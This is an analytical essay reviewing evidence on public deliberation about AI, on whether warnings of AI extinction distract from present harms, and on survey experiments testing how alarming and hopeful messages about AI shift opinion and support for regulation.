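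Bianca Wylie, a Canadian writer on technology and democracy, told a parliamentary committee that AI "starts to make sense when we talk about it in a specific context", such as manufacturing, health care or a dentist's office, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Wylie argued that legislators should hear from people who work in those places, because what looks beneficial or harmful differs completely between sectors. Wylie also complained that even critics of AI prefer to go deep into its complexity when they should first ask what anyone is trying to achieve with it.

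Wylie's approach overlaps with the case for talking about practical uses, but it starts with an earlier question. Someone who promotes an AI program to dentists asks how it could help them, while Wylie would first ask what dentists and patients need, which might be another receptionist. The approach fits less well when one model serves every sector at once. No dentist can say whether a company should train a more powerful model, and if such a model could escape human control, no sector's regulator would be responsible for that danger. Wylie's question about purpose still applies, though, because legislators can ask a company why it wants to build superintelligence before they discuss how to make it safe.

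### What critics say about dialogue

A dialogue reaches few people. About one Briton in 3,000 attended a meeting of *GM Nation?*, one of the largest exercises of its kind. Defenders can reply that a jury has only twelve members and that a trial is not meant to educate the country. This is a good answer if the organisers choose participants as carefully as a court chooses jurors and if someone acts on their conclusions. The comparison holds for the 77 people whom the organisers recruited, but not for the thousands who chose to come.

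Dialogue is also slow. The British debate on GM crops ended two years after it was recommended, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. But questions about control and responsibility change more slowly than the technology. In 2003, people in Britain wanted regulators independent of both government and industry, which would make as much sense for AI today, while much of what the scholars in 2020 said about AI's abilities was soon out of date. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within two years, but they have good reason to warn people now and can do so while a dialogue is going on.

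The nanotechnology experiment raises another difficulty, because a panel that hears balanced evidence might split according to its members' values. But the people in the experiment spent about ten minutes alone with a questionnaire and couldn't question an expert or hear from someone who disagreed with them. It is an open question whether such discussion would bring them closer together. Agreement may also be the wrong standard, since a government can learn a lot from finding out precisely why people disagree.

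The most damaging criticism is that a dialogue can help a sponsor justify a decision it has already made or will make regardless. The aftermath of *GM Nation?* gives critics good reason for suspicion. Rowe and colleagues count genuine influence on policy among the criteria for a successful exercise, along with transparency and early involvement. For AI, meeting these criteria would mean holding the dialogue before a government signs a contract or drafts a bill, stating in advance which decisions are still open, and publishing a response to each recommendation, with reasons for any refusal. A sponsor who won't agree to that should call the exercise market research, so that participants know what they are taking part in.

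## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many people who want experts to talk about present harms say that warnings of extinction distract from those harms. Noema lists "regulators, the public and other AI researchers" among those the warnings could distract, but distraction would work differently for each. A warning distracts a member of the public if it makes them care less about, for example, biased hiring software. It can distract a newspaper, a foundation or a legislature without changing anyone's opinion, by taking up pages, money or hours that would otherwise have gone to hiring software. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the worry as being about finite "talent, funding, and attention", and institutions control much of all three.

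Experiments have tested whether talk of extinction draws individuals' attention away from present harms. The same claim about institutions remains untested, because the only data are scattered counts that weren't designed to test it.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

The main evidence on individuals comes from three preregistered survey experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21; and 4,800 Americans on June 13. None of the 10,800 participants took part twice.

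In each study, one group read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as an existential risk. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three sets would be written the same way.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. The second study therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether it will happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did), and the third asked about capability, likelihood and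 impact.

If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, those who read the extinction headlines should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
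| Capability | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

*Source: Hoes and Gilardi.*

Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas distraction would make them negative. Only one, the +0.18 in Study 1, is significant after adjustment. Participants had not ignored the headlines, which raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the five-point scale. Both increases remained significant after adjustment.

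The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold to justify dismissing the result on that basis alone. Study 3 provides a better reason to doubt it. Its estimate was +0.11, and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. But Study 3, unlike Study 2, had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The fall could have been real for some people under some conditions. The simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16, which is small on a ten-point scale.

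Five alarming headlines do not make people noticeably less worried about present harms, at least not straight afterwards. Study 3's null result is informative because all three of its estimates on ten-point scales rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

This evidence is much less informative about months of repeated coverage. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between risks. A person can rate both extinction and biased software eight out of ten, but time spent reading about one can't be spent reading about the other. The first two studies did ask people to rank risks, but the published conclusion is based on the ratings. And the control group read nothing, while a real front page has limited space, so an article about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest. To measure the effect of that replacement, researchers would have to compare people who read about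 extinction with people who read about present harms.

The data are also from early 2024. Anyone who followed the news in September 2026 saw far more than five headlines about extinction, many of them quoting people who build AI, so the effect may not be the same. Hoes's summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, was that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. This summary fits the evidence better than the article's title does.

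### Do worries about AI go together?

A new reason to fear a technology rarely makes people calmer about the old ones, which is one reason to expect that talk of extinction won't distract them from present harms. Someone who reads that developers may lose control of AI might also start to doubt the software at the local hospital. The +0.18 estimate in Study 1 fits this, but the estimate shrank to +0.12 in Study 3 and was no longer significant. The evidence that concern about present harms doesn't fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it rises.

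People seem to distinguish existential risks from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which identifies questions that people answer alike, and found that questions about existential risks and questions about present harms formed separate groups. In Study 3, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. Yet they rated the impact of the two about the same, perhaps because some of them were not picturing the end of humanity.

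Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the study by saying that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought that campaigners on extinction and those on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

### The argument, premise by premise

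The distraction claim usually appears in opinion pieces, which rarely spell out how the distraction is supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
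3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than the warnings, because it could have both attracted investors and alarmed scientists. Even if the warnings did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present problems.

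Executives are also prominent in the debate, but they had power and money before anyone asked them about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down risks. They concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they don't think talk of extinction causes the lobbying.

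They are less convincing on how companies frame the debate. One of their examples is Google, which took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. There, a company was reacting to a present harm that embarrassed it. Their other example is a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This is barely relevant, because a company can silence its staff and still prefer to talk about the distant future in public.

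Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is always zero-sum, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend a research budget on removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That is about right, but refuting a premise doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Extinction talk could still distract in a way they don't list, such as by drawing young researchers into a different field. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

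### Newsrooms

If talk of extinction crowded out other subjects in the news, coverage of present harms should have fallen, or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It covers 5,846 articles that mention AI, published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share that used language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380.

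The researchers also read 400 sentences about danger. Broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences, but so did much of the discussion of specific dangers such as fraud and abuse grow. With total coverage rising this fast, crowding out is difficult. Suppose no article mentioned extinction at first, coverage then grew by a factor *g*, and extinction took up a share *s* of the new total. Coverage of everything else would change by a factor of

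*g* × (1 − *s*)

Coverage grew by a factor of *g* = 842/132, or about 6.4, so coverage of everything else would have shrunk only if extinction took up more than 84% of the later total, which it plainly didn't. A simple count can't rule out that present harms would have received even more coverage without the warnings. The search engine the researchers used may also favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the growth. Their data end on May 31, 2023, one day after the extinction statement.

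*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers that were really about AI, published up to October 2023. Of these, 31 centred on short-term risks and 11 on long-term ones, while 32 did not centre on any risk. Articles on short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's launch. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles and computer scientists 15, none of them about long-term risk. The sample is small, and one of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title translates as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". A colleague classified those two.

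Larger counts cover a longer period but don't compare before with after. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, by the harms they described. Of the articles in American outlets, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0% AI safety and failures. That last category includes ordinary unreliability as well as extinction, so extinction alone accounted for less than 20.0%.

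*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found that articles mentioning both AI and risk rose from 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen used software to find recurring topics in those articles and matched them to types of risk by similarity of wording. No topic matched AI system safety or discrimination. This is weak evidence because the matching is crude, but the 25-fold rise suggests that stories about AI risk mostly displaced stories about subjects other than AI.

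### Researchers, funders and legislatures

*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified academic papers on AI ethics and AI safety from 2020 to 2025. Fairness stayed near 40% of the ethics papers and privacy near 22%. Researchers in AI ethics therefore kept studying their usual subjects, but these shares don't measure whether ethics as a whole shrank relative to safety. Safety research became less theoretical. Agent foundations, its most abstract branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, while work on attacking and constraining models grew.

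There is even less evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued grants to AI ethics organisations as a sign that donors didn't stop supporting them. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That is nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, and a few grants can't show what donors would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

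State governments in the US have mostly ignored extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 state AI committees, all but one of them from 2023 or later. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports. The committees did neglect some present harms, with only 16% mentioning damage to the environment, but talk of extinction can't have been the cause. They put more effort into discussing AI's benefits. When the researchers scored the reports for thoroughness, the benefits in health care got 23 of a possible 36 points and the risks got 17.

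A U.S. Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the future of journalism and election deepfakes among their subjects. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar mix in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content.

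The veto is now out of date as evidence. California enacted a law on catastrophic risk in September 2025 and New York followed in December, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act, which would require large developers to undergo an assessment of catastrophic risks every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Legislators clearly give such risks more time than they did in 2023. To find out whether they would otherwise have spent that time on present harms, someone would have to count the bills and hearing hours on both subjects before and after May 2023, preferably in some legislatures where the warnings got a lot of attention and some where they got very little.

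## What alarming and hopeful messages do to opinion

Warnings of extinction don't seem to reduce people's concern about present harms, but this doesn't establish whether they increase support for regulation, or whether talk of AI's benefits reduces that support. Only a few experiments have tested messages about AI, so we start with health campaigns, where researchers have studied frightening messages since the 1950s.

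### Fear, and the belief that a remedy exists

A fear appeal tries to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat, as when an anti-smoking campaign shows a picture of a damaged lung. According to the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used theories of such messages, a frightened person can react in two ways. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls these danger control, acting to avert the threat, and fear control, resisting the message to get rid of the unpleasant feeling. The reaction depends on efficacy, the person's belief that something can be done about the threat and that they can help do it. A smoker who thinks quitting is possible and worthwhile may try to quit, while one who doesn't may look away from the picture.

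The idea that fear leads to avoidance is older than the model. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces it to 1953 work by Janis and Feshbach, which described people who stopped paying attention, turned on the speaker, or forgot the threat and played it down. Some reactions to warnings about AI look like this. But a listener who accuses the speaker of marketing may also have a point, so the theory doesn't justify dismissing critics.

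Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this theory and several others in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They gathered 248 samples with 27,372 participants, some of whom had received a frightening message and others a milder one or none. To combine answers from different scales, they converted each result to

*d* = (average after the frightening message − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

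where a higher average means attitudes, intentions or behaviour closer to what the message recommends. The mean *d* was 0.29. With the standard deviation of 1.6 from the Wisconsin survey, that would be just under half a point on a seven-point scale.

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished a strong claim about efficacy, that a frightening message without an efficacy statement backfires, from a weak one, that it only works less well. The data supported the weak claim, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average. Results of single experiments vary widely around that average. In one with 555 participants, *d* was −0.01 without an efficacy statement and 0.81 with one. In a much smaller one, the frightening message did slightly better with no efficacy statement (1.42) than with a full one (1.22). A warning without a remedy is therefore less effective than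 it could be, but it probably isn't useless or harmful.

A message can say that a remedy works (response efficacy) or that the audience is able to carry it out (self-efficacy). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined these separately in 158 comparisons. The average effect was 0.35 when the message said that the remedy works and 0.18 when it didn't. The average was about the same whether or not the message told people they were capable (0.29 with, 0.31 without). These averages mostly compare different experiments, which also differed in other ways, so they are less reliable than a result from one experiment. Applied to AI, they suggest that someone who wants support for a treaty should explain why it would work before assuring listeners that anyone can write to a senator. They also fit the advice in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the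 Social Implications of AI* (2026) to move away from stories of inevitable harm, because such stories imply that no remedy would work.

Health messages are only partly comparable to messages about AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, where the remedy is usually something a person can do alone. A tetanus vaccine protects whoever gets it, regardless of what others do, and doctors can point to evidence that it works. Protection from a dangerous AI system would depend on governments and companies, and nobody has tried a treaty on superintelligence. Messages about the environment and other societal issues are more comparable, and their average effect was only 0.06, or a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. That figure is based on 11 comparisons.

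Tannenbaum and colleagues' data also include a 1965 experiment whose messages threatened the listener, the listener's family or the whole nation. The effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. Each comparison had fewer than 30 participants, so the margin of error is about 0.8 either way, which is too wide to conclude that people don't care about threats to a nation.

Campaigners on AI may have an easier task than campaigners against smoking in one respect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better when they recommend something people do once, and signing a petition is more like getting vaccinated than giving up cigarettes. But most of this research measures what people say rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a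 fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

### One hopeful article and one alarming article

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen published the most useful experiment on AI itself in Science Communication in 2025. In May 2024 they gave one group of Americans a 426-word mock news article about the benefits of AI, including more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, better public safety through facial recognition, and teaching tailored to each student. Another group read a 405-word negative version on the same topics, including the risk that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other participants had also read.

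The hopeful group had 829 people, the alarming group 877 and the control group 1,330. All answered on seven-point scales, and the table shows how far each article moved the average from the control group's.

| Outcome | Hopeful article | Alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
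| Federal regulation of AI is important | not significant | +0.21 |
| Science solves problems rather than creating new ones | not significant | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | not significant | +0.31 |

*Source: Palm and colleagues.*

A fall of 0.80 is large for one short article. It would be half a standard deviation if the answers were as spread out as those in the Wisconsin survey. The effect on regulation was about a quarter of that size. Many Americans already wanted more regulation, which leaves less room for an increase. A person can also expect AI to do harm without trusting the federal government to prevent it.

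The hopeful article didn't reduce support for regulation, which is relevant to the suspicion that people talk about AI's benefits to fend off rules. Readers expected more good from AI but still wanted the government to regulate it, much like the Germans who thought AI would make life easier.

Palm and colleagues call the fourth outcome trust in science. But participants answered a question about whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, and someone could choose the second answer while trusting scientists completely. Even so, an article about AI changed what people said about science in general. The last outcome is a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a risky technology until it understands the dangers.

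The article's text gives exactly the same coefficients and p-values for support for developing AI as for the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks (+0.24 with p = 0.002, and −0.67 with p = 0.001). The match could be chance, but a copying error is far more likely. Anyone citing either result should first check it against the full tables in the article's supplement.

The second problem is more serious. Palm and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article. The control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. Removing fast readers from only some of the groups can make the groups differ despite the random assignment. If a share *r* of a message group is removed, and the people who stay would have scored *D* points higher than the people removed even without an article, then

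measured effect = true effect + *r* × *D*

If the three groups were equally large at the start, their final sizes imply that *r* was roughly 0.36. If careful readers were also initially a little more than half a point gloomier about AI than fast readers, *r* × *D* would be −0.20. The true effects on expected impact would then be +0.60 and −0.60, and the alarming article would have no advantage.

These numbers are hypothetical, and careful readers could equally be more cheerful about AI, in which case the alarming article had an even larger effect than it appears to. The comparison between the two articles is much more reliable, because the 30-second rule applied to both. Their readers ended up 1.20 points apart on the expected impact of AI, a big difference after a couple of minutes of reading. We can't tell with confidence how much of that difference came from hope and how much from alarm.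 Giving the control group an unrelated article of the same length, with the same 30-second rule, would have solved the problem.

### Shorter messages and narrower subjects

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested much weaker messages on 1,936 Americans in March 2020, long before ChatGPT. Some read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it would disrupt lives and could end humanity, and the rest read both sentences or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one and 2.50 after neither. Support differed significantly between the hopeful and alarming groups, but neither differed significantly from the group that read no message.

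In Palm and colleagues' summary of the same experiment, 59% of people supported developing AI after the hopeful sentence, 58% with no message and 55% after the alarming one. The alarming sentence appears to have three times the effect of the hopeful one in these percentages, but an equal effect in the averages. Each group had fewer than 510 people, so gaps of one and three percentage points could easily be due to chance, and neither measure can show which sentence had the stronger effect.

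Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. Pictures of menacing film robots such as the Terminator had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) when those pictures appeared with the alarming sentence, and highest (2.70) when pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri appeared with the hopeful sentence. People may need a sentence to help them interpret a picture.

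Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how hopeful and alarming paragraphs of about 140 words changed the views of 2,142 people in the United States on AI and the environment. In the hopeful paragraph, participants read that AI, combined with other policies, could cut the energy use of American buildings by 40%. In the alarming one, they read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. On a scale from −100 to 100, the hopeful paragraph raised the belief that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points, and the alarming one lowered it by 29.4.

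The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of the hopeful message, which would contradict Palm and colleagues, but the evidence for this effect is thin. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies fell by 4.2 points after the hopeful paragraph (p = 0.069) and rose by 5.4 after the alarming one (p = 0.027). Both p-values are one-sided, so they count only changes in the predicted direction. A conventional two-sided test would double them, and neither result would be significant. The hopeful paragraph's effect did reach significance when the paragraph was credited to a news outlet (−6.0, p = 0.034). But crediting a news outlet rather than a scientist made a difference for only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, so there is little reason to think that the news version was special.

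The changes of 4.2 and 5.4 points would be about 0.13 and 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The alarming article in Palm and colleagues' experiment changed support for regulation by 0.21 points. The two experiments' results are therefore more alike than their summaries. In both, reading one text had a small effect on support for regulation, and the hopeful text's effect was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

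The most recent experiments come from Germany. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. According to the published summary, the progress version increased trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

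That number applies to only a third of the sample. The researchers had also varied how the article described the chatbot, as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. Their equation for trust gives the effect of the progress version as

neutral description: 0.43

human-like description: 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03

machine-like description: 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05

The article's slant affected trust when the article didn't describe the chatbot's character, and made practically no difference otherwise. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured people who had read about risks, while readers of the progress version didn't need reassurance. That is plausible, though the adjustment of −0.40 was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment also had no group without an article, so it can't show whether hope raised trust or alarm lowered it.

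In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or alarming article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no significant direct effect on their trust in the chatbot (+0.11, p = 0.33). Readers of the hopeful version felt less fear, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. Experience with AI could override what people have read about it, but the results could equally be due to the article and the conversation being about different subjects.

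### Hope about the danger itself

The hopeful messages so far were about AI's benefits. In a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested hope about reducing AI's risks. The study divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, one of which was a control. The other three read articles explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of them. One article was only frightening, a second stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and a third moved from fear to hope.

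The frightening article raised the perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Fear explained most of the increase, but readers also found this article less credible, which reduced the effect. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

The tone of the article made little difference to support for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, which an automated summary posted under Roniger's account presents as a finding, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Roniger's analysis suggests that the hopeful article did well because its readers thought regulation would work and found the article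 more believable. If so, the result fits what Bigsby and Albarracín found about response efficacy. In the terms of that research, an article that describes a catastrophe and then ways to prevent it is a fear appeal with a remedy, even if its tone is hopeful.

People can also see a danger without supporting a remedy. Roniger wrote in reply to a reader that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. A speaker may gain little by frightening them further, and might do better to explain what the regulator would do and why it would help.

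Roniger acknowledges that the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and that the three articles, all written by Roniger, differed in more than emotion. Because there was only one article of each type, something else in the text could have caused any differences between their effects. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it shows that an article about catastrophic risk can increase support for regulation whether or not the ending is frightening.

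### Is alarm stronger than hope?

Many researchers expect bad news to move people more than good news. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies in which messages about environmental harm had the greater effect on attitudes. The next table compares the AI experiments that tested both a hopeful and an alarming message against a control group. It shows how far each message moved the average answer in its own direction, as a share of the scale's full length.

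| Outcome | Experiment | Hopeful | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of AI | Palm and colleagues | 7% | 13% |
| Support for AI | Bingaman and colleagues | 2% | 2% |
| AI's effect on the environment | Brodeur and colleagues | 10% | 15% |
| AI's effect on humanity | Brodeur and colleagues | 1% | 5% |
| Stricter environmental rules | Brodeur and colleagues | 2% | 3% |
| Subsidies for AI in heating and cooling | Brodeur and colleagues | 8% | 3% |

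Alarming messages had the larger effect in four rows, though only slightly for environmental rules. But the messages may not have been equally strong, and an extreme alarming article will naturally change opinion more than a mild hopeful one. We can check this for Brodeur and colleagues' study because they asked readers what the paragraph said about AI's effect on the environment. The average answer was above +70 for the hopeful paragraph and below −70 for the alarming one, so readers thought the two were about equally extreme.

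The control group's own average was +8.5. That put the hopeful paragraph about 61 points away from what people already believed and the alarming one about 78 points away. If people move a fraction *w* of the distance between their own opinion and the message, then

hopeful: *w* = 20.5 / (70 − 8.5) = 0.33

alarming: *w* = 29.4 / (70 + 8.5) = 0.37

On this rough calculation, both paragraphs moved people about a third of the way. Most of the alarming paragraph's apparent advantage arises because people started out slightly optimistic and so had further to move toward pessimism.

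Alarming messages may still affect opinions beyond their immediate topic more than hopeful ones do. Readers of the alarming paragraph about electricity also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the hopeful paragraph had no similar effect. In Palm and colleagues' experiment, only the alarming article changed views of science and precaution. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that their own result may instead reflect a difference in topic, since the alarming paragraph was about AI in general and the hopeful one was mainly about buildings. That difference may also explain why the hopeful paragraph had more effect on views of subsidies, which were for AI that controls heating and cooling.

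The hopeful paragraph also made people keener on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while the alarming one had no significant effect on any of them. But the alarming paragraph reduced how much people expected to use chatbots by 9.3 points, and the hopeful one had no significant effect on this. A speaker should probably expect an alarming message to change opinion at least as much as a hopeful one of similar length and scope. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that alarm is twice as powerful, though a quick look at Palm and colleagues' results suggests it.

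Differences between the experiments, such as the length of the message, matter at least as much as the difference between hope and fear. Bingaman and colleagues' sentence about the end of humanity had less effect than Palm and colleagues' 405 words about schools, jobs and surveillance, although its subject was far worse. Detail probably makes a message more effective too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia became more concerned about AI after reading a story about its harms, and that stories about an identifiable victim raised concern more than stories with statistics.

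The choice of outcome matters even more. Brodeur and colleagues' paragraphs moved the same readers' beliefs about the environment by 10% to 15% of the scale, but their views on regulation by only 2% to 3%. People who have just read that AI uses as much electricity as Ireland will naturally rate it worse for the environment, and some may be repeating what they read. To change their view on regulation, they also have to decide that rules would help. Messages will therefore look much more powerful in an experiment that measures only beliefs about their subject than in one that measures views on policy.

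### Competing messages, repetition and time

In nearly all these experiments, people read one text and answered questions straight away. Outside an experiment, someone may hear a warning about AI one day and see an advertisement for it the next. Bingaman and colleagues did include a group that read both sentences. Its average, 2.55, was not significantly different from that of any other group. The sentences may have cancelled out, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Roniger's mixed article didn't test competing messages, because both halves presented the danger as real. Palm and colleagues recommend testing hopeful and alarming arguments against each other.

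The experiments also can't tell us what happens when people hear the same message again and again. Suppose half the effect of an article fades each week. An alarming article that lowers expectations by 0.80 points today would then account for only 0.05 points four weeks later. But a person who read a new article like it every week, each with the same effect, would build up to a fall of 1.6 points, because

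0.80 + 0.40 + 0.20 + … = 0.80 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.6

The same result could reflect a passing mood or a lasting change in public opinion, depending on how quickly the effect fades and how often people hear the message. Nobody has measured either rate for messages about AI.

Surveys over time give only weak evidence of how these messages affect opinion. In a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, Brewer and other researchers found that use of technology news predicted how support for AI changed. But people choose their own news, so those whose views were already shifting may have sought out technology news. The flat trend in Pew's surveys since August 2023 is also hard to interpret. Perhaps the effects of warnings fade, perhaps hopeful messages and useful products offset them, or perhaps the people whom warnings can persuade had already heard them by then.

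Researchers could run a better experiment fairly cheaply. They could send randomly assigned groups a hopeful article, an alarming one, both, or an unrelated one every week for two months, then question everyone again a month after the last article. They would have to include people who stopped reading, because if fear does lead to avoidance, the evidence would be in who drops out of the alarming group.

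## Which messages move people to act

Almost every experiment on alarming and hopeful messages ends with a questionnaire, but campaigners want people to sign petitions, write to legislators, give money or change their vote. Someone who has just agreed that AI is dangerous may do none of these things.

### Believing it and ranking it

In a Yahoo News survey, 53% of US adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but only 20% thought it very likely (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Answers to other predictions in the same list also make the survey weaker evidence of belief than the 53% suggests. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) must have called both likely, although the two are hard to reconcile.

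Concern is also lower than those answers imply. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (March 2026) reports that 41% of respondents were concerned about a technology ending the human race, while 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development and 84% about misinformation.

Even real concern about AI may not affect how people vote. Political scientists call how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about its salience. A voter may want strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans to name the country's main problem in their own words. In 2026 about 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, while 17% named the cost of living and 26% the government. Even if everyone in that 1% had extinction in mind, their share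 would be about one-fiftieth of the share who told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

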